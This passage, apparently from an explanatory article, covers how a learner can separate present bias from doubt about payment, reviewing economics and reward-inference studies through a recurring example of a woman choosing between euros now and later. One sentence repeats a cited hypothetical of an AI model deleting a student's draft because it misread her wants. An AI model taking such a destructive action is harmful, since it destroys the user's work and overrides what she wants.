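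Resolute people also complicate the test of asking Petra again on day 30. Suppose she trusts the payer completely and has hyperbolic tastes with k = 0.02, but always judges her options as she did on day 0. On day 30 she still values the 100 euros at 62.5 and the 110 euros at 63.2, so she waits, as doubting Petra does. On every day, the ratio between the two values is the same for resolute Petra as for doubting Petra, so apart from noise they always make the same choice between these two promises.

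Resolute Petra isn't present-biased, because she keeps to her plans, but a learner would be wrong to infer doubt from her patience on day 30. A guarantee on day 0 would distinguish her from doubting Petra, since only doubting Petra would then wait a week for the 110.

### Putting things off

An observer who sees only when someone finishes a task, such as filing a tax return, cannot infer present bias from lateness alone. Present-biased people tend to put such tasks off, but people without present bias may also wait because they hope to have more time tomorrow.

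Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, give the example of a parking fine due within ten days, with a 5-dollar penalty for missing the deadline. The trouble of paying varies at random from day to day. One person has no present bias and typically puts the trouble at about 2.70 dollars. The other has present bias (β = 0.7), is sophisticated about it, and typically puts the trouble at 1 dollar, but with much more variation. The probabilities that they pay on any given day differ by less than one percent.

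Suppose the chance that someone does a task, given that they haven't done it yet, never falls as the deadline approaches. Heidhues and Strack prove that for any β and δ, some distribution of daily costs and benefits fits this pattern perfectly, as long as the person is either sophisticated or fully naive. So the timing can't rule out that the person is time-consistent.

This holds even though Heidhues and Strack make assumptions that help the observer. They assume that the costs and benefits are drawn independently from the same distribution every day, that the person knows that distribution, and that the observer knows the exact probability of finishing on each day.

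Researchers can get an estimate by assuming a shape for the distribution, but the estimate then depends on that shape. In another of Heidhues and Strack's examples, a time-consistent person has five days to do something whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The observer knows the mean and spread of these values but assumes the wrong shape. The true β is 1, but assuming a normal distribution gives an estimate of about 0.82, a logistic distribution 0.76, and an extreme value distribution 0.57. The normal distribution fits so closely that a researcher with a finite sample would have little chance of noticing the mistake.

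Heidhues and Strack prove that, under the same assumptions about costs and benefits, even people who know they are present-biased never want an earlier deadline. Seeing whether a person asks for one therefore doesn't help tell present bias from justified impatience.

An observer can learn more from how much the person would pay at each point to have someone else do the task. The value of waiting falls quickly as the days run out for someone who is waiting for an easier day, and more slowly for a present-biased person. In the five-day example, the observer would learn almost nothing about β from these amounts, but with 20 days of them, an observer who already knows that δ = 1 can estimate β precisely.

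### Separating β from δ

Economists can also restrict what people's rewards depend on. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) show in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that some restriction is necessary. Even if the reward for one action is known, any behaviour can be fitted perfectly by some set of rewards for the other actions, whatever β and δ are.

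They then use exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that something affects a person's future but not the reward for an action today. In one of their examples, the price of a rival brand of margarine shouldn't affect how much a shopper gains from buying a given brand today. But if buying the given brand makes the shopper loyal to it, the shopper may care what other brands will cost later. So if the rival's price affects whether the shopper buys the given brand today, the shopper must be thinking ahead.

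With two such restrictions, the data usually leave only a finite number of possible pairs of β and δ. In a simple three-period example, they leave just one. Two periods aren't enough, because they reveal only the product βδ, the weight the person puts on the next period.

Even with three periods, β and δ are hard to estimate separately because they have almost the same effect on behaviour. Abbring and colleagues simulated a million people with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, and repeated this 100 times. Their estimates were spread along the curve βδ = 0.4, which includes both β = 1 with δ = 0.4 (no present bias) and β = 0.5 with δ = 0.8 (a lot of present bias). So a learner may be quite sure that someone gives the next period 40 percent of the weight of the present, but have little idea how much of that discounting comes from present bias.

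*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2022) gets unique values for β and δ by assuming that rewards stay the same as the final period approaches. Any change in behaviour over time must then be due to the person having less future left to consider. The method did well in simulations, but like that of Abbring and colleagues, it works only for sophisticated people.

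### When Petra's beliefs may be wrong

All of these results about discounting take the person's beliefs as known. Skalse and Abate build the workings of the environment into their model of the person. Heidhues and Strack assume that people know how their costs and benefits vary, while Abbring and colleagues and Tsubota assume that people know the true probabilities. But in Petra's case the learner has to infer what she believes.

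To see what difference this makes, suppose she is patient apart from any present bias. Let b be her true present-bias factor, s the chance of payment she believes in, and S the actual chance. She values a later payment of x euros at b × s × x. A learner that assumes her beliefs are correct will use S instead of s, and will therefore infer

β = b × s / S.

| True present-bias factor | Chance of payment she believes in | Actual chance of payment | β the learner infers |
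|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 85% | 95% | 0.89 |
| 1 | 85% | 100% | 0.85 |
| 0.85 | 100% | 100% | 0.85 |
| 0.85 | 95% | 80% | 1.01 |

If the payer is completely reliable, the learner infers a β of 0.85 whether Petra wrongly believes that 15 percent of promises fail or trusts the payer but is present-biased. In the last row, she is present-biased but trusts the payer too much. The two errors roughly cancel, so she looks unbiased.

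More data won't fix this. Observing more of Petra's choices and more payments improves the estimates of b × s and S respectively, but doesn't show what she believes. If she doubts a reliable payer, each further payment makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Her doubt may be reasonable if she hasn't seen the payments the learner has.

In the same way, if she wrongly believes in a constant daily hazard, the learner will infer a δ that is too low.

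A learner could instead assume a discount function for Petra and infer her beliefs. Tsubota describes a 2021 paper by An and colleagues that does this for people who discount exponentially. If such a learner assumed that Petra had no present bias, it would infer in the fourth row that she thinks 15 percent of promises fail, although she trusts the payer completely. An and colleagues' method and Tsubota's each assume the quantity that the other estimates. To estimate both, the learner needs other information.

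### Observing people in several environments

One such source is a change in how the environment works. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 result by Cao and colleagues that an observer can recover people's rewards up to a constant by watching them in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2024 paper in which Yao and colleagues identify both rewards and discount factors by comparing experts who plan over different horizons.

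A guarantee that Petra trusts changes the environment in this way, because it sets s to 1 and lets the learner measure b separately.

Observing Petra in more environments doesn't help if the learner is unsure what she believes in any of them. Suppose it watches her deal with ten payers. It can measure ten products b × s, but her present bias b and her belief s about each payer make eleven unknowns. An eleventh payer would add one more equation and one more unknown. The learner needs to know already what she believes about at least one payer, perhaps because it has asked her.

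Alternatively, the learner could assume a rule that connects Petra's beliefs to the evidence she has seen. Suppose she began by thinking that every default rate was equally likely, and has since seen this payer keep 98 promises out of 98. By Bayes' rule, she should now think there is a 99 percent chance that it will keep the next one. She should value 110 euros in a week at 108.9, and if she still takes the 100 today, doubt can't be the reason. This works only if Petra noticed the payments and learned from them. If she didn't, she might still take the 100 out of doubt, and the learner would mistake that doubt for present bias.

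### Known rewards

If people's goals are known, a learner can sometimes infer their beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust give the example of a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. The researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game. With that assumption and some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, they could infer from where players chose to serve how the players thought each choice affected their chances of winning. A game of tennis lasts only a few minutes, so the researchers had little reason to worry about present bias.

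Knowing Petra's rewards helps less, because her choices between money now and money later still reveal only b × s. The learner can avoid this, for example, by having her choose between 100 euros from a bank she trusts and a larger amount from the payer she doubts, both due in 30 days. Any discounting for delay then affects both payments equally and cancels out. If she is risk-neutral and thinks the payer she doubts has an 85 percent chance of paying, she will ask for at least 117.65 euros. But the learner still has to assume that she trusts the bank.

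### Choosing between partial trajectories

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a way to learn what people want even when they are wrong about how the world works. The learner shows someone two partial trajectories, which are short sequences of states and actions, and asks which they prefer. The person judges each one by the rewards along the way and by where they think it will lead:

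score = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + V(s_T).

Here r is the reward for each step, s_T is the state in which the trajectory ends, and V is the person's estimate, which may be wrong, of how well things will go from there. The learner estimates r and V together from many comparisons. If two trajectories end in the same state, V is the same for both and cancels out, so the person's choice depends only on the rewards.

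Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one wall and come back through the opposite one, so this person gave high values to the other corners, which seemed close to the goal. The two people made different choices, but the learner recovered the same reward function from both. If it had treated their beliefs as correct, it could have inferred that the mistaken person wanted the robot in those other corners.

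The method needs a lot of data. When the trajectories were short and never ended in the same state, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when people's estimates of the future had more influence on their choices, and faster when both trajectories ended in the same state.

The learner could describe to Petra one sequence in which she gets 100 euros today and another in which she waits a week and gets 110. She is paid in both, and both end with the payer owing her nothing, so she no longer has to guess whether the payer will keep its promise. If she is patient and only doubted the payer, she will prefer the sequence with the 110.

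But the learner can't use this method to find out whether Petra has present bias. Marklund and Van Roy assume that people care almost equally about rewards at any date, so their model has no parameter for present bias. If biased Petra imagines herself at the start of each sequence, she may prefer the one with the 100, and the learner will conclude that she dislikes waiting a week enough to give up ten euros to avoid it. If she judges the two sequences from the outside, she may prefer the one with the 110, just as doubting Petra does, and still take the 100 when someone offers it to her.

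## Measuring people's beliefs about risk directly

A learner can also ask Petra how likely she thinks the payer is to pay. Her choices reveal only the product b × s, where b is her present-bias factor and s is her estimate of the chance of payment. A learner that knows s can divide by it to get b.

Suppose Petra would accept no less than 93.5 euros today in exchange for 110 euros in a week, so that b × s = 0.85. If she says the payer is certain to pay, b is 0.85. If she puts the chance of payment at 95 percent, b is 0.89. If she puts it at 85 percent, b is 1, and doubt explains all of her impatience. If she puts it at 70 percent, b is 1.21, which would mean that she values the promise at more than its expected value. She might enjoy taking risks, but more likely she didn't act on the belief she stated.

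Any impatience that doubt about payment doesn't explain could come from present bias, a steady preference for earlier money, or an attitude to risk. If Petra has square-root utility, believing she has a 92 percent chance of being paid is enough to explain why she would accept 93.5 euros. A learner that uses her 92 percent estimate but assumes she is risk-neutral will infer a bias she doesn't have. Even after correcting for her attitude to risk, the learner needs data on whether she breaks plans she still endorses to distinguish present bias from a steady preference for earlier money.

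### Asking students about delayed money

For *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, three researchers at the University of Tokyo asked 31 students to choose between smaller sums immediately and 1,000 yen after each of seven delays, from one week to 25 years. The students then chose between certain and uncertain sums without any delay, which measured their attitude to risk. Finally, they stated as a percentage how sure they were that they would get the money after each delay. All the sums were hypothetical.

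The stated probabilities fell to about 60 percent at one year, and a hyperbola fitted them better than an exponential curve. Students whose probabilities fell faster also tended to discount faster, with a rank correlation of 0.467 among the 26 students for whom the researchers could estimate both rates.

If doubt alone explained discounting, students should value a delayed payment the same as an immediate gamble with the same chance of success. The researchers estimated how steeply each student's valuations fell as the stated odds got worse. This measure didn't correlate significantly with the student's discount rate, and they concluded that doubt doesn't fully account for discounting. With so few students, though, only a correlation of about 0.4 or more would have been significant.

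Based on the fitted curves, one student valued 1,000 yen in a year at 115 yen but put the chance of getting it at 98 percent, so doubt can't be the reason for this student's impatience. Another valued the same payment at 924 yen but put the chance at about 1 percent. This student disliked gambling, and valued a 50 percent chance of an immediate 1,000 yen at only about 39 yen. For 16 of the 26 students, the stated probability fell faster with delay than the value did. Perhaps these students assumed when choosing that the hypothetical money would arrive, and thought about the risk only when asked.

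The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. A student who had just turned down the later money could justify that choice by stating a low probability, which would produce a correlation even if doubt had played no part in the choice. The researchers asked the probability questions last because asking them first might have made students think of delay as a risk. A learner could avoid both problems by asking Petra about the payer on a different day from her choice.

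The students' answers could have this hyperbolic shape without the uncertainty about the hazard that Sozou's argument assumes. The researchers point out that someone who believes in a constant hazard, but perceives long delays as shorter than they are, would state probabilities that fall in a similar way. To tell these explanations apart, a learner could ask Petra about a one-week wait on day 0 and again on day 30. If she starts with Sozou's prior and an average hazard of 2 percent a day, her answer should rise from 88 to 92 percent. If her sense of time is the cause, her answer will stay the same.

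The researchers also suggest measuring pure impatience as the difference between how people discount delayed payments and how they discount immediate gambles. We could ask Petra how likely she thinks the payment is, then offer her an immediate gamble that pays 110 euros with that probability. If she stated her belief correctly and values the gamble more than the promise, the difference comes from the delay itself, whatever her attitude to risk.

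### Uncertainty about the size of a reward

Someone can be sure of getting a payment and still not know what it will be worth. Suppose Petra is certain she will be paid next week, but in shares that are equally likely to be worth 40 or 180 euros then. The average is 110 euros, but with square-root utility she values the shares at 97.4 euros, so she takes 100 euros today instead. If the only question is whether she expects to be paid, she will say yes, and the learner will misclassify her dislike of risk as present bias.

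Story, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, built a model of this kind of uncertainty. They assume that the size of a reward drifts at random, so its variance grows in proportion to the delay. If people discount a reward according to its variance, the discount function is

d(t) = 1/(1 + mσ²t),

where σ² is the volatility, or how fast the variance grows, and m is the person's aversion to risk. This is another hyperbola, although the payment is certain and its average size doesn't change.

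Three experiments tested the model on data from 158 people. In the first, 20 people learned how the prices of wheat, chicken and beans changed from week to week. They then stated the lowest guaranteed price they would accept immediately instead of the market price up to 18 weeks later. The weeks were simulated and all the payments came on the same day, so nobody had to wait. People still discounted the more volatile products more steeply.

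The second experiment used real delays of up to 17 weeks and measured beliefs separately. Each of its 47 participants gave a range that they were 90 percent sure would contain the future price. For the volatile product, these ranges implied a typical weekly price change of 4.17 pounds, when the true figure was 3.50. The researchers had told participants that the other product's underlying price was fixed, but the ranges they gave for it still implied a weekly change of 2.08 pounds.

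Story and colleagues measured risk aversion with a separate set of lotteries. People discounted more steeply if they were both averse to risk and gave ranges that widened quickly with delay. Beliefs and attitudes measured outside the choices therefore helped to predict how impatient people were.

In the third experiment, with 93 people online, the stated ranges were much less useful. They implied volatilities of 0.55, 0.48 and 0.65 for products whose true settings were 0, 1.5 and 3.5. Yet people again discounted the more volatile products more steeply, so they had apparently learned something about the prices that their answers didn't reflect. The model also predicted choices better when it used the group's average price forecast than when it used each person's own, the reverse of the first experiment. If Petra answers carelessly, a learner may do better to assume she believes what people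 in her position usually believe.

It isn't clear how much ordinary impatience comes from this kind of uncertainty. People who reacted more to volatility in the task also discounted ordinary money more steeply, but in the third and largest experiment the correlation was only 0.22, or about 5 percent of the variation between people. Noise in both measures could have lowered the correlation.

### Bed nets in Odisha

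In *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025) used stated beliefs to estimate present bias from real purchases. They studied 566 households in rural Odisha, the Indian state with the most malaria. In late 2007, a microlender offered its clients insecticide-treated bed nets on credit. A single net cost 173 rupees, when a day of farm work paid about 50. The insecticide wore off, so owners needed to re-treat the net after six months and again after twelve, for 15 rupees each time. Clients could instead choose a commitment contract, which cost 203 rupees and included both re-treatments.

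About half the households bought at least one net, and the buyers split almost evenly between the two contracts. After six months, households re-treated 36 percent of the nets on the standard contract and 92 percent of those on the commitment contract. After twelve months, the figures were 19 and 84 percent.

Before the sale, interviewers asked people to hold up between zero and ten fingers to show how likely an adult was to catch malaria within a year with no net, with an untreated net and with a treated net. About three quarters said that malaria was certain without a net, and a similar share said that regular use of a treated net removed the risk. On average, people expected one episode to cost a working man about 2,900 rupees, including lost earnings. Many households therefore turned down a net that, by their own estimates, would save them far more than it cost.

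### From stated beliefs to β

Mahajan and colleagues estimate how much weight people put on the future partly from how people's choices vary with their beliefs. Their exclusion restriction is that, given a household's current health and income, its beliefs about next year's malaria affect its choices only through the future it expects, not through its satisfaction today.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. With softmax noise, the logarithm of the odds that a household buys a net is

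(net satisfaction from buying today) + βδ × (expected reduction in malaria risk) × (harm from malaria).

Suppose malaria does 5 units of harm. One group of households believes that a net reduces the risk by 50 percentage points, and another believes 90. The groups are otherwise alike, so satisfaction today cancels out when the learner compares them. The expected benefits differ by 0.4 × 5 = 2 units. If half of the first group buys nets and βδ is 1, then 88 percent of the second group should buy them. If only 55 percent of the second group does, βδ is about 0.1.

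Mahajan and colleagues separate β from δ by using decisions made at different times. When a household buys a net, the cost and benefit of re-treating it are both in the future, so the household compares them using δ alone. When re-treatment is due, the cost is immediate and the benefit is weighted by βδ. Sophisticated households foresee this change, while naive ones don't. The researchers prove that their data can identify β and δ separately for sophisticated households, but give only a range for naive ones without another assumption. Their main estimates assume that all households share the same δ.

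| | Time-consistent | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of households | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| Estimated β (standard error) | 1 by definition | 0.06 (0.06) | 0.16 (0.07) |
| Share of standard-contract buyers | 68% | 24% | 8% |
| Share of commitment-contract buyers | 66% | 25% | 9% |

The estimated δ is almost exactly 1, so time-consistent households hardly discount the future. But for a naive household, saving 100 rupees in six months is worth only about 6 rupees today. This present bias is extreme compared with the estimates Mahajan and colleagues cite, which put β between 0.83 and 0.90 in laboratory tasks, at 0.55 for gym attendance, and at 0.37 for preventing high blood pressure in rural Punjab.

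The data don't show which group is more biased. The standard errors are large. When the researchers let δ differ between consistent and inconsistent households, the estimates become 0.10 for naive households and 0.05 for sophisticated ones, both still far below 1.

The shares of the three types also depend heavily on an assumption. Mahajan and colleagues calculate all three from a single number, ψ, using a formula from genetics. The consistent share is ψ², the naive share is 2ψ(1 − ψ) and the sophisticated share is (1 − ψ)². Setting ψ to 0.6 gives 36, 48 and 16 percent. Once the data determine the consistent share, the formula fixes the other two, and the naive share can't exceed half of the households.

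The researchers let ψ depend on whether people had reversed their preferences in choices between earlier and later sums of real money, much as Petra does on day 0. About a quarter had done so. The estimated share of consistent households was 35 percent among them and 36 percent among the rest, so this standard sign of present bias was almost useless for telling the types apart.

Naive households bought more of the commitment contracts than sophisticated households did, mainly because there were three times as many naive households. Mahajan and colleagues also report slightly higher demand per naive household, but the shares in the table imply nearly equal rates. Strong present bias also reduces the value of commitment, which may partly explain why sophisticated households weren't keener to buy. Suppose re-treating a net costs 16.5 rupees and later saves 100. With a β of 0.16, guaranteeing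 the re-treatment in advance is worth only about 13 rupees at the time of purchase.

### Testing the exclusion restriction

Mahajan and colleagues can't test the exclusion restriction directly, although they think it plausible. It would fail if people who expect malaria worry about it now and a net gives them immediate relief. Strong beliefs would then increase purchases for a reason unrelated to the future, and the estimate of β would be too high. The restriction could also fail if people's wants shape their beliefs, for example if people who want nets learn more about them.

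The timing of the questions is also a concern, because interviewers recorded beliefs in March and April 2007, before an autumn campaign taught every village about treated nets ahead of the sale. If the campaign brought people's beliefs closer together, the earlier differences would have had little effect on who bought, and the model would wrongly attribute this to indifference to the future. The model also assumes that beliefs stay fixed, so it can't represent someone like doubting Petra, who changes her estimate over time.

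Noisy answers would have a similar effect. If the two groups' stated beliefs in the example above differed by 40 points but their real beliefs differed by only 20, a true βδ of 0.2 would look like 0.1. Some of the apparent present bias in Odisha could come from this noise, since many of the answers were zero, five or ten fingers and most respondents weren't used to thinking in probabilities.

The interviewers asked about malaria, its cost and future income, but the estimates don't include beliefs about whether the survey staff would return to re-treat the nets, how long a net would last, or how often the family would sleep under it. This last belief could matter a lot, because households already owned about one net for every three people, but only 16 percent of people had slept under one the night before. If a family expects to use a net half the time, it should expect roughly half the benefit,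 and a learner that assumes regular use will underestimate the family's β.

The researchers also didn't report how much people trusted the promises of money in the questions about earlier and later sums. They set every payment at least a month away so that trust wouldn't affect the choices, and they note that every household included a client of the lender. But delaying both payments removes the effect of doubt only if the extra wait for the later one adds no risk.

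Suppose a perfectly patient person has Sozou's exponential prior, with an average hazard of 8 percent a month. They value 10 rupees in one month at 9.26 and 12 rupees in four months at 9.09, so they take the earlier sum. They value 10 rupees in four months at 7.58 and 12 rupees in seven months at 7.69, so they wait for the later sum. The researchers would count this switch as evidence of present bias, although it comes entirely from doubt about whether the payments will arrive. To rule this out, they would have needed to ask people how likely they thought they were to receive each payment.

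### Inferring beliefs from tasks with known goals

If what people say may be unreliable, a learner can instead observe them doing something whose goal is known. In the tennis study that Rawat and Rust describe, for example, the server wants to win the game.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine proposed something similar in 2018 for people operating machines. A learning algorithm first infers how a person thinks the controls work by observing them do tasks with known goals. It then uses this estimate of the person's belief to infer what they want in other tasks.

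A learner could apply this idea to Petra by offering her a choice between two bets. The first pays her 10 euros in a week if the payer has kept its promise by then. The second pays her 10 euros in a week with a known probability q. If u(10) is the value she puts on winning, she prefers the first bet when

s × u(10) > q × u(10), which means s > q.

Both bets have the same prize and date, so her present bias and the curvature of her utility cancel out. If she switches from the first bet to the second when q rises above 85 percent, she thinks the payer has an 85 percent chance of paying. Any doubt she has about whoever runs the bets affects both equally.

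The bets may still give the wrong answer if Petra dislikes unknown probabilities, since she will then choose the second bet even when q is somewhat lower than s. She may also choose the second bet because she is already counting on the payer for 110 euros and doesn't want to lose both sums at once. The learner should therefore keep the prize small, or ask her to bet on promises the payer has made to other people.

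### Noisy answers and excuses

A learner that uses inverse planning can use Petra's stated belief as further evidence. Doubting Petra, with an average hazard of 2 percent a day, thinks there is an 88 percent chance that the payer will pay in a week. Biased Petra thinks payment is certain. Suppose she says 90 percent. Her answer favours the risk explanation by 6.7 to 1 if people's answers are typically within about 5 points of what they believe, but by only 1.6 to 1 if they are typically off by 10 points.

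Excuses also weaken the evidence. Suppose that half the time, biased Petra justifies her impatience by answering exactly as doubting Petra would. Even with errors of only 5 points, an answer of 90 percent would favour the risk explanation by just 1.7 to 1. Asking her repeatedly would average out random errors, but not an excuse she gives every time.

Polite answers cause the opposite mistake. If Petra acts on an 85 percent chance of payment but tells the payer's representative that she is 99 percent sure, the learner will infer a b of 0.86 even though she has no present bias. Having someone unconnected to the payer ask the question would help, as would comparing her answer with her choice between the two bets.

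### Comparing beliefs with the actual risk

Once the learner has measured Petra's belief, it can check whether she is right by comparing that belief with the payer's actual failure rate. To judge whether her belief is reasonable, it also needs the evidence she has seen. In each row of this table, Petra says there is a 15 percent chance that the payer won't pay.

| What Petra has seen | Actual chance of non-payment | Her belief |
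|---|---|---|
| 3 failures in 20 payments | 15% | Accurate and reasonable |
| 3 failures in 20 payments | 5% | Reasonable but false |
| No failures in 98 payments | 1% | Unreasonable and false |
| No failures in 98 payments | 15%, after a loss she hasn't heard about | Accurate by luck, but unreasonable |

The second row could easily happen. A payer that fails 5 percent of the time will fail at least 3 times in about 1 of every 13 runs of 20 payments. Petra would have no way of knowing that she had seen an unlucky run. The learner could show her the payer's full record, and she should then lower her estimate. If she does and still takes the 100 euros, doubt cannot be her only reason.

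A reasonable estimate also depends on what she believed before she saw any payments. If she first thought every failure rate was equally likely, 3 failures in 20 would give an estimate of 18 percent rather than 15. Someone who has dealt with many dishonest payers could reasonably start out more pessimistic, although 98 payments without a failure should outweigh most such experience.

The bed-net study compares people's beliefs with trial results. Most people in Odisha thought that treated nets gave almost perfect protection, but a review of trials found that nets reduced malaria episodes by about 50 percent compared with no net. Mahajan and colleagues estimated that present bias caused extra malaria costs of 812 rupees for the median household using people's own beliefs, and 488 rupees using the trial results. Both figures are well above the price of a net. Beliefs also affect the estimate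 of β. If households privately thought nets were less effective than they told interviewers, it would take less present bias to explain why they didn't buy them.

A learner needs a separate measure of belief to make this check, because undue pessimism looks the same as a lower discount factor. Seeing how a person's choices turn out can't replace that measure. In *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies*, Burk and Averbeck (2023) simulated agents that chose between a small immediate reward and a larger one several steps away, with some chance of losing the larger reward at each step.

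When the agents expected a 99 percent chance of surviving each step but the true chance was 55 percent, those with a discount factor of 0.6 earned more than those with 0.99. Both groups had the same false belief, so the impatient agents did better only because they cared less about the future.

The same could happen to Petra if she takes the 100 euros because of present bias and the payer goes bankrupt three days later. She would have made the better choice, but her impatience still wouldn't have been justified. Before the outcome is known, the learner therefore has to ask her what she believed and what she had seen or heard that led her to believe it. If her answer looks unreasonable given the payments on record, she may know something about the payer that isn't in the learner's data.

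## What goes wrong when the learner assumes the wrong explanation

A learner that can't ask Petra about her beliefs may have to rely on the explanation its designers built in. If that explanation is wrong, the learner will still predict her day-0 answers well, but it will misjudge what would help her.

Suppose Petra is present-biased, but the learner infers that she doubts that the payer will pay. Taking the 100 euros is sensible for someone with that doubt, so the learner keeps helping her take them. The mistake also affects choices where both options have the same wait. If the payer offers her 110 euros in 30 days and her bank offers 105 euros on the same date, Petra wants the 110 because she trusts both, but the learner will pick the bank's offer for her.

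If Petra doubts the payer but the learner assumes she is present-biased, it will urge her to wait for payments that may never come, or remove the 100-euro option she is keeping in case the payer gets into trouble. Once that option is gone, the learner can't observe that she would have waited on day 30 anyway, so it loses the evidence that could have corrected its mistake.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a false belief that a learner could mistake for impatience. A student starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

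### What a wrong model costs

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a learner loses by having the wrong model of a person. They simulated people whose true wants they knew. They created eight kinds of irrational people, each by changing one part of a rational planner's calculation. Some chose noisily, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen.

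The first test used 20 small random worlds with ten states and two actions each. The learner was given up to 30 steps of a person's behaviour and had to infer which of 64 reward functions the person had. When the learner had an exact model of the person's irrationality, it often did better than with a rational person. This happened for seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, at one or more strengths of the bias.

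In a driving simulation, the learner finds out more about what a driver wants when the driver is short-sighted. A driver who plans well ahead merges between two other cars whether or not they care much about speed, so the learner finds out almost nothing about what they want. A short-sighted driver goes off the road to overtake if they care a lot about speed, and merges if they care less. With four possible reward functions, the learner typically gave the true one a probability of about 50 percent when the driver planned three steps ahead, but only 25 percent, no better than a guess, when the driver planned seven steps ahead.

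These gains depend on the learner knowing the bias. When the learner assumed that irrational people were rational apart from softmax noise, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see the larger one further off. The learner concludes that the two rewards are worth about the same.

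Chan and colleagues also found that a rough model of the person may be good enough. A learner that knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong, or that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, often still did much better than one that assumed softmax noise. But this may not hold when actions vary continuously, such as how hard to turn a steering wheel. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 result by Hong and colleagues that, in such settings, even a tiny error in the model of the person can make the inferred rewards almost arbitrarily wrong.

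Two of the eight kinds of people are loose matches for the two versions of Petra. The pessimists shift probability from good outcomes to bad ones, as someone who distrusts a payer might. But they only distort the true probabilities, so a payer that is certain to pay still looks certain to them. They also stay equally pessimistic however long a promise survives, so they are more like the stubborn doubter than doubting Petra.

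The hyperbolic discounters don't reverse their plans. In the formula that Chan and colleagues use, each step of delay turns a value V into V/(1 + kV). A reward worth V on arrival is therefore worth

V/(1 + nkV) = 1/(1/V + nk)

when it is n steps away. If each step is a day, postponing both of Petra's payments by 30 days adds 30k to both denominators, and the payment that was worth more before is still worth more. This person can't give both of Petra's answers, so the experiments tell us little about what happens when a learner confuses doubt with present bias.

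### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues had already tried to build a learner whose designers wouldn't need to choose a bias. It adjusted a neural network that imitates planning until the network's plans matched what simulated people did. These people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Others were overconfident or underconfident, meaning that they underestimated or overestimated the chance that their moves would go wrong.

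One version of the learner first received 7,000 examples labeled with what the person wanted, then inferred what the person wanted in 1,000 more. Another version received no such labels, but started from the assumption that people plan almost perfectly. Shah and colleagues compared both with learners that assumed either perfect planning or softmax noise throughout. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect by acting on each learner's conclusions. The noisy people in the table also made random slips.

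| Simulated person | Assumes perfect planning | Assumes softmax noise | Learns bias, some wants known | Learns bias, no wants known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Naive, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Sophisticated, noisy | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Underconfident, noisy | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
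| Average of all 12 kinds | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Learning the bias helped on average, but the largest gains were for noisy hyperbolic discounters, and only when the learner knew in advance what some of the people wanted. For people who misjudged risk, learning gained at most about two points over the better of the two fixed assumptions. It still has some value in that case, because a designer wouldn't know beforehand which assumption was better. But these results give little reason to expect a learner to discover that people misjudge risk just because its designers let it infer the bias.

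Using the network also lowered performance. When the simulated person was a perfect planner, a learner with an exact planning formula reached 98.1 percent, but one with the network reached only about 87 percent. A learner that neither knew anyone's wants nor started from near-perfect planning collected almost no reward, because it couldn't tell whether people were seeking rewards or avoiding them.

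Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling how people plan. The network learns from many examples of behaviour paired with the rewards the person was pursuing. On the grids Shah and colleagues used, this method came close to the maximum for every kind of simulated person, including those who misjudged risk.

Schwarzer and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot arm. In one task, the demonstrator only reached towards the place where an object should go and never picked the object up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82 percent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that simply imitate the demonstrations made no progress. Such results usually require a lot of data. With another set of misleading demonstrations, performance on this task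 fell from 78 to 2 percent when they cut the training set from 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each to 80 tasks with 100.

The method can handle a mistaken belief about risk if the people in the training data were mistaken in the same way. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, the method makes the best possible use of the behaviour it is given, but only if that behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training data. The proof does not apply if a bank guarantees Petra's payment and the training data contain no guaranteed payments. A belief that changes as promises go unbroken is less of a problem if the training data show people's beliefs changing in the same way.

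When people who want different things behave identically, the method returns the average of their rewards. For example, if the training data contain equal numbers of the two people who buy gym memberships and go home, the averaged rewards are 0 for buying, −8.5 for exercising and 15 for the later benefits. The learner will recommend exercise to both, which is right for the person who wants the benefits and slightly wrong for the one who likes having a membership. Its output will never show that there were two kinds of people. The method also requires training data from people whose wants are already known.

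### People who are still learning

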